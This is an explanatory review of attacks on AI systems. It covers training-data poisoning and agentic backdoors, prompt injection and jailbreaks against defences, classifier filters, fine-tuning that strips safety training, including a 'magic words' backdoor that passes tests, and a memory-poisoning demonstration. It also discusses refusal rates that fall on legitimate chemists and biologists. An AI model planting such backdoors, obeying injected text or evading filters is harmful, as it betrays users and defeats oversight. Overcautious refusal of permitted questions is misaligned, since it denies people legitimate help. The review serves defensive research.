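An attacker who had to poison a constant percentage of the training data would need about 208,000 documents for a collection of 10 trillion tokens. If the required number is constant instead, 250 documents are still enough, and a bigger collection helps the attacker because it includes more sources that outsiders can write to. However, this is an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens.

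Filtering is also harder if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 25,000 and a filter removes 99% of them, the remaining 250 may be enough.

The pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. With poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned the post-training of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. For this attack, however, the attacker needed access to post-training data, which companies usually keep private.

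### From gibberish to a harmful action

The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. This caution is reasonable because stealing a file requires a model to produce a working command in the right situation, which is harder than writing gibberish. The 72 models also never went through post-training, which works directly against harmful behaviour.

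In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This nearly eliminated the backdoor from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They had also poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo after pretraining, and 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on that model to under 30%.

The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor, so they can test for a backdoor that causes harmful compliance only after safety training.

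In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with a harmful action through all the stages of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 short documents.

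One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in ordinary work without any action by the attacker. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the hostile command on 92.7% of test requests. With the other trigger, a rare string of symbols hidden in something the agent reads, it issued the command on 10.5%. Agents trained without poison never issued the command. Poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests of ability.

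In these percentages, a request counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. An agent that issued the command in only 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%, so the risk in a single attempt may be much lower. The measure makes sense when an attacker gets many tries, but it isn't comparable with a success rate per attempt.

Far less is known about small doses. The largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 documents and the rare string, but on only 0.8% when there were twenty times as many documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate at the higher dose to noise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. A similar amount of poison thus had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was harmful and the model had gone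 through post-training. Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of training data the same throughout, so their study could not test whether the number of documents needed for a harmful action stays constant as training data grows.

Studies also differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, attack success rose from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 51.9% and 92.7% for the larger ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after post-training. They tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias through post-training, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept under 15%. Both results can be true, because ordinary post-training may correct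 a general preference without changing the response to a particular trigger.

### Getting into the final training set

All these experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish it and hope that it survives until training, because developers strip menus and other clutter from web pages and then discard most of what is left.

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted as comments on other people's web pages is to reach a model's training data. They searched for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, then ran the pages through the filters that the developers of Olmo, an open language model, use to prepare their data.

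| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the filter for quality | 47.1% |

These shares multiply to about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned ones into the final set, which software that posts comments automatically could do. Advertisements do not work because their content never reaches the plain text that developers keep.

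Attackers could also reach more of the training data through comments than through Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

The 0.13% estimate does not account for spam protection and moderators, which would stop some of the comments, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites. They started from pages that a crawler had already collected, and they tested one open set of filters. The largest developers may collect and filter pages differently.

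The comments were also very short, averaging 37.5 words, whereas the documents that produced gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may have much less effect than 250 documents. Some developers use a model to paraphrase their text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed the gibberish poison, which is the attack with the strongest evidence from training, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

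An outsider could plausibly get poisoned text into a developer's final training set, but none of these experiments followed a planted document from a live website into a working model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

### Filtering data and recording its origin

The filters in the table blocked 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments that had survived conversion to text, but they also blocked 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. They reject bad writing and hardly distinguish an attack from a genuine comment. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or comparing successive copies of a page to spot new text. They did not measure how much poison these measures would catch or how much useful text would be lost.

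Hu and colleagues compared poisoned documents that imitated conversations with an assistant, which a filter could find by their format, with poisoned documents in ordinary prose. The prose documents were harder to filter out and more effective. With the file-path trigger and the largest agent, attacks using them succeeded on 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations.

Another defence is to record where data came from and check that it has not changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maker of an image list publish a hash of every picture, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. Someone who downloads a replaced picture will then find that its hash differs from the published one. Six of the ten collections adopted such checks. However, a picture also fails the check if its owner has only resized it or saved it in another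 format. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

Hashes only show that a file hasn't changed since the maker listed it. A poisoned comment already on the page by then would pass the check.

### Scanning finished models

If poisoned data gets through, the developer or a customer can still look for the backdoor in the finished model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on this from 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. The teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but on large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets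 off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions. Finding backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible triggers to search.

A newer form of weight analysis focuses on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan of the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. At first the scan flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the models used for comparison. After a correction, it flagged none of the 6 and still caught all 50 backdoored models in the test. Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scan that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would have a 5% chance of passing all six.

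Customers often can see a model's answers but not its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a search that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. On backdoored models, the search found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 rounds (2.16%), compared with 0.83% when the researchers kept repeating the same prompt. On clean models, it gave 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds. A tester would run many rounds, which raises the chance of both finding a trigger and getting a false alarm. If false alarms occur evenly, a clean model has about a 29% chance of at least one in 200 rounds. The search found 10 triggers in 142 rounds on one backdoored model, but none in 200 rounds on another.

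Other detectors inspect each input while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tailor a model to a task. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 inputs that contained a trigger and let through 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. ONION, an older detector, rejected 72.10% of the inputs with a trigger and let through 94.39% of the clean ones. If the firm received 1,000 honest emails a day, a detector with LoRAScan's error rate would block about 34 of them, and somebody would have to check those by hand.

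Detectors can also fail completely on types of backdoor they were not designed for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a detector called BEAT on backdoors hidden in the layer that turns words into numbers. BEAT did not find them because they do not fit its assumptions.

Finding a trigger that works does not prove that someone attacked the model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a test of detectors on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, found that some of the strings that set off bad behaviour were general ways around safety training that nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, where a model can learn to associate cows with grass, a natural mistake that an attacker can exploit much like a backdoor.

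The newer detection tests all used backdoors that researchers planted through fine-tuning, so the detection rates may not hold for backdoors planted by poisoning pretraining data. A scan that compares a model before and after fine-tuning would presumably miss a backdoor that was already present before fine-tuning. The theorems on undetectable backdoors show that no scan can work on every model.

Finding a backdoor doesn't remove it either. Reese and colleagues report that the methods they tested can weaken a backdoor, but defenders cannot be certain it is gone. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, for example by allowing only listed commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue the hostile command, which such a check can block.

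## Experiments on attacks against deployed models

Even without tampering with the training data, an attacker can try evasion, altering an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. Most experiments on evasion, like most of the theorems, use images, where the limit on the attacker's changes is easy to state.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on each example with the worst permitted change made to it. For a linear model, simple arithmetic gives that change, but for a neural network a program has to search for it using the gradient. The gradient has one number for each colour value in the picture, which shows whether raising or lowering that value slightly would increase the loss, and how steeply.

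Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that most later work builds on. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. For each batch of training pictures, their program worked as follows:

1. Shift every picture by a random amount within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, and move each colour value 2 steps in the direction that raises the loss.
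3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, then take the next batch.

The search for the most damaging input changes has to start afresh after each update to the network's weights, because the update alters which changes are worst. The search also has to be thorough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on changes found in a single large step, it learned to cope with those changes but had no resistance to changes found by a longer search.

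Seven moves may not find the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but with almost the same loss. This suggests that a much worse change is rare or hard to find with gradients, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under a 20-move attack. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this kind of loss was unavoidable for their artificial task.

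Training also takes roughly eight times as much computation, because each update needs seven gradient calculations for the attack before the one that adjusts the weights. The network has to be large as well, since small networks trained against the strong attack put every picture in the same class. Once trained, the network is no slower than any other of its size.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. By November 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects results from the leaderboard, lists a 2023 model at 71.1%, so the current record is at least that high.

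| CIFAR-10 model | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on RobustBench, November 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best listed by CodeSOTA | not listed | 71.1% |

Much of the early gain came from additional training pictures. The same network design as the 2020 leader, trained without them, reached only 57.14% under attack and 85.29% on unaltered pictures. This fits the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require more data than accuracy does. The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness is also not fixed, because the 2020 leader beat the 2017 model both under attack and on unaltered pictures.

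Even so, a model with 71.1% robust accuracy fails on nearly three in ten pictures after changes that a person would hardly notice. The limit of 8 steps is also a narrow threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that training against changes of this kind gives only limited protection when the attacker's changes are constrained in a different way.

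### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence from a leading conference ranks near the bottom of the 2020 leaderboard, with 93.79% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.26% under attack. Similar results go back years. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single 2018 conference that were claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker.

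That can happen by accident. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value before it reaches the network. A very small change to the picture then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, but the standard attack can't find them, and the defender records a high robust accuracy. Random changes to the input can also mislead the search.

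Athalye and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence and kept to the limits its inventors had chosen. They broke six of the seven defences that hid the gradient completely and one partly. Four fell to 0% robust accuracy when they tested the defence on its own. The two defences that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy, close to what its inventors had claimed.

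They also listed warning signs that a tester can check without inventing a new attack. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who cannot. With no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. If any of these expectations fails, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, that suggests the defence's high score reflects a weak attack.

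### Twelve defences of language models

Researchers who turned to language models mostly went back to weaker tests. They often tested a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks.

Some of the defences addressed prompt injection, and others addressed jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get round the model's restrictions. They worked in four ways:

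- Three changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks.
- Four placed a separate filter around the model to detect hostile text.
- Two relied on a secret, such as a hidden test task that a hijacked model would fail.

Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each of 12 defences. Some attacks were programs that generated a text and revised it based on the defended system's response. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, which trained the model on attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

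Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles mail, calendars and messages. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, seven of them gave these results:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
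| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (hidden test task) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but most of them still succeeded, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed almost in half. Changing the prompt had very little effect on ordinary tasks but gave almost no protection.

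The fixed attack in the table never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Testing a worthless defence on this model with only the fixed attack would therefore have made it look perfectly secure. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models, and Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise these rates. All the models in the study now have successors, so the percentages are dated, but a fixed list of attacks has the same flaw whichever model is tested.

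The program could make up to 800 queries for each scenario and needed only one success, so a single hostile email would succeed much less often than these rates suggest. Most contest entries failed, and fewer than 1 in 100 worked against some combinations of model and defence, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that works. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the program attacked, the contestants together broke every one, while the program broke 69%. The best individual among those who attempted them all broke 75%.

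Nasr and colleagues recommend testing a defence by giving skilled people full details of it and making it easy for outsiders to attack. They consider automated attacks necessary but not sufficient, since people can sometimes break defences that automated attacks cannot. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because the models commonly used to grade such tests can be fooled. A tester can report at most that a serious attempt to break the defence failed, and how much effort went into it.

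Nasr and colleagues did not test designs in which the agent sets its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have failed against such designs in most of the chosen scenarios, though these designs suit only some tasks.

### The cost of input and output filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of using filters in a working product. Its filters, called constitutional classifiers, are models trained to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples are synthetic, and a written set of rules, called the constitution, defines what counts as harmful.

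*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the early version raised computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. That increase in refusals is only about 19 conversations, so chance alone could easily have changed it by a third or more.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing its classifiers needed. The early version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers could get past it with answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the request. A single classifier that checked both together was harder to get past, but it needed 50% more computing than the pair.

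The final version therefore works in two stages. A very small classifier, called a probe, uses numbers that the language model already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because an alarm only triggers a second check.

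Anthropic ran this system for a month on real traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, ending on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier designs, counting as a serious breach any attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Filter | Computing, relative to the early version | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real queries refused |
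|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the early version in this table also added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the final version adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

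On a like-for-like basis, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of queries for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the early design to 0.05% for their final design. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%, which makes the fall look larger. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and some of those queries deserved refusal, so the share of wrongly refused queries is lower. But the refusals will mainly affect the minority of people who ask about toxins or pathogens, including chemists and biologists with legitimate reasons. In a separate test, the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions than the larger classifiers did.

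Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious breach. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. The ranking in the table is uncertain because there were so few breaches. At the early version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 breaches, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final design and the two before it could easily be due to chance.

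Anthropic also tested its own product here, though it paid outsiders to attack it. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the design with a small classifier followed by a larger one. Experts outside that programme did find one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Nasr and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which a defence holds until someone better equipped attacks it.

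Still, these filters did much better than the ones on AgentDojo. One likely reason is that their task is narrower. Instructions for making a nerve agent have a recognisable subject, however the attacker words the request, whereas a hostile email to an office assistant may contain only a request to send an ordinary-looking message to an ordinary-looking address. Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of getting past the early filter to hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

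### Altered road signs

In the experiments above, the attacker controls the exact input, but an attacker trying to fool a car's camera must alter a physical object and cannot control the distance, angle or light. The best-known early test used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the classifier misread the sign as the attacker intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

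That classifier was the researchers' own, and it only had to name a sign. A car's system must first find the sign in the scene, using an object detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites studies in which altered signs did not fool detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Both findings came from a few tests and gave little idea of how ordinary cars would fare.

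Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States, and rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars.

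This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, and they drove past the sign three times for each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transferring attacks between models. Poor copying is unlikely to explain the difference, because the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

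Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car model. The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work. The two that worked had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, while an attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is how cars store signs in memory. They showed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, removed it and waited for up to a minute. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory after the wait and kept it there until they had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If the car has ten independent chances to recognise the sign and the stickers work 90% of the time, the sign stays hidden through all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Early studies usually averaged the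 success rate over video frames, so they would have reported 90%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car model that did not keep signs in memory also resisted every attack, and the model that failed did keep them. Differences between the cars' software and the public detectors probably matter at least as much. The tests were also small, with three runs at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

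The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because the attacker has to fool the car only once. A fake that works on 10% of looks would succeed at least once in ten looks about 65% of the time. A later experiment fits this reasoning. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake speed-limit and children-crossing signs on commercial systems from two leading brands, driving past each sign ten times. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

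Together, the experiments suggest that it is difficult to hide a real sign from a modern car but may be fairly easy to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. They measured only what the car displayed. A false speed limit on the dashboard misleads a driver who trusts it, but whether the car brakes in response depends on the rest of its software.

### Copying a model and inferring its training data

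Each answer from a deployed model also reveals information about the model. The simplest case is a linear model that reports its total, which an attacker can copy exactly. If it has 10,000 inputs, it has 10,000 weights and one constant, so copying it takes 10,001 queries. An input of all zeros reveals the constant, and changing one input at a time from zero reveals each weight. Copying a neural network is harder. Attackers usually collect many questions and answers and train another model to imitate them, which produces a similar but not identical model.

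In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to mathematical equivalence, for under $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. A single layer is a small fraction of a model. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the attack harder.

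A copy is also useful for evasion, because the attacker can use it to search for adversarial examples in private. Mądry and colleagues tested this with an independently trained copy of their network. An attack designed on the copy lowered the original's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while the same attack designed on the original lowered it to 50.0%.

Limiting queries slows this kind of theft. At 100 queries a day, copying the linear model would take more than three months, unless the attacker opened several accounts. The same limit would slow prompt injection much less, because when Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

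An attacker may instead want to know whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was included. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so stronger tests compare the loss with that of similar models trained without the record. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on language models of up to 1 billion parameters. Under practical conditions, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack identified the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Limiting queries offers little protection, because checking a record may take only one.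 Withholding the exact probabilities of words should help more, since the attacker needs them to calculate the loss.

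## Experiments on attacks through updates

A deployed model gets worse if it isn't updated as the world changes. Spammers change their wording, for example, and customers change their habits. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, calls this problem performance decay and traces much of it to drift, a change in the inputs or in the correct answers to them. Owners therefore update their models, but each update gives outsiders another chance to influence what the model learns and can undo protection from earlier training. It also makes old test results unreliable, because they describe a model that is no longer in use.

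An update can mean several different things at the invented firm:

| Kind of update | Example | What changes | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | The spam filter learns from the past week's reports | The whole model | Anyone who sends mail |
| Fine-tuning | The firm trains the assistant on its old letters | The weights of a finished model | Whoever wrote or chose the letters |
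| Learning from feedback | Staff rate replies, and training favours the ones they liked | The weights | Anyone who can rate |
| Replacing the supplier's model | The assistant's maker switches to a new version | Everything the firm did not build | The supplier and its data sources |
| Writing to memory | The assistant saves a note about a supplier | Stored text, but no weights | Anyone whose text the assistant reads |

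### Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Assistants learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. To see whether this survives fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models further, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst grade:

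| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The ten "obedient" examples contained nothing harmful, so neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged them. The damage from training on Alpaca and Dolly is perhaps more worrying for the firm, because it happened without an attacker.

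Researchers are still working out why harmless data has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 paper, lists several explanations. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of an answer, or only a small part of the weights, so further training can easily overwrite it. Models may also tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data.

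Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly helps. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 23.0% of requests instead of 91.8%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not reduce it further.

Those models are now old, but the problem remains. *GradShield* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 100 unusual examples picked from harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. Attackers have also become better at hiding their intent. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes one method that writes harmful requests and answers in code, so that each example looks harmless. Another trains the model on harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply, which gets past defences that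 protect only the first words of an answer.

According to *DataShield* (2026), the remedies either protect the weights or filter the data. To protect the weights, a developer can freeze those that matter most to safety, repair them after training, or penalise changes to them during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a penalty that adapts as training proceeds. Filtering removes harmless examples that affect the model much as harmful ones do. Both approaches may make the model learn the new task less well, because they limit how much it can change or how much data it sees.

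Testing the model again after fine-tuning should catch accidental damage, but an attacker can train the model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that included three "magic words" and on 100 refusals without them. The resulting model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the magic words and 63.3% of those with them.

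### Feedback and shared training

Attackers can poison feedback in much the same way. If someone consistently prefers harmful answers whenever a certain word appears, training on those preferences can create a backdoor. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rando and Tramèr that used poisoned human feedback to plant a general way around a model's restrictions. Outsiders usually have no access to post-training, but anyone with an account has some access if the product is trained on its users' ratings.

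Frequent updates also let an attacker spread an attack over many small changes. In the earlier example, 100 hostile messages raised the spam score of "tender" from 0.2 to 0.71. Suppose the attacker sends ten a week instead, and the honest mail stays the same. The score rises to 0.33 after the first week, 0.42 after the second and 0.49 after the third, and never changes by more than about 0.13 in a week. A check that allows weekly changes of up to 0.15 would pass every version. Comparing each version with a trusted one from before the attack would reveal the change by the second week.

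In federated learning, participants influence the weights directly. Each downloads a shared model, trains it on private data and sends the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them and starts the next round. Hospitals, for example, could train a model together without exchanging patient records.

An average of participants' updates is easy to attack. Suppose nine honest participants would each raise a certain weight by 1, and a tenth sends −100. The average is then (9 − 100) / 10, or −9.1, so one participant has decided the result. The server could instead use the median, or middle value, which would still be 1.

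*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that medians and similar defences work best when honest participants agree. If five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, two attackers who send −5 move the median only from 1 to 0.9. But honest participants can send very different values when their data differ, as with a children's hospital and a heart clinic. If the five send −5, −2, 1, 4 and 7, the same two attackers move the median from 1 to −2, and their values don't stand out.

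Averaging the changes in small groups before taking the median partly helps, because it brings honest values closer together. An attacker can respond by registering many false participants. Privacy protection can also prevent the server from calculating a median, because secure aggregation in its basic form reveals only the sum of all the changes.

### False memories

An agent with lasting memory can change its behaviour without training, because it saves notes, such as a user's preferences or a supplier's contact details, and reads them in later sessions. An ordinary prompt injection stops affecting the agent when the session ends, but a false note may influence it months later.

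Hu and colleagues include memory poisoning, such as Chen and colleagues' *AgentPoison* (2024), among the attacks that work but require access that a stranger on the web wouldn't have. A demonstration by the security company Forcepoint suggests that an attacker can poison an assistant's memory with just a web page. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a travel assistant used a browser tool to read a page containing text invisible to human visitors. The tool extracted all the text, and the assistant saved the hidden part as a trustworthy fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake provider. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed.

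Forcepoint proposes scoring each note for risk before the agent saves it, and rejecting the risky ones or asking the user about them. This score is another filter, and the adaptive attacks on prompt-injection filters give little reason to rely on it alone. The firm using the assistant could also keep suppliers' account numbers in an ordinary database that the assistant cannot change. A false note could then still mislead the assistant without redirecting a payment.

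### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Many developers build on models that others trained. Cursor, which makes programming tools, for example, based its Composer 2 agent on another company's model, Kimi K2.5. If such a model contains a backdoor, the developer might hope that further training will remove it.

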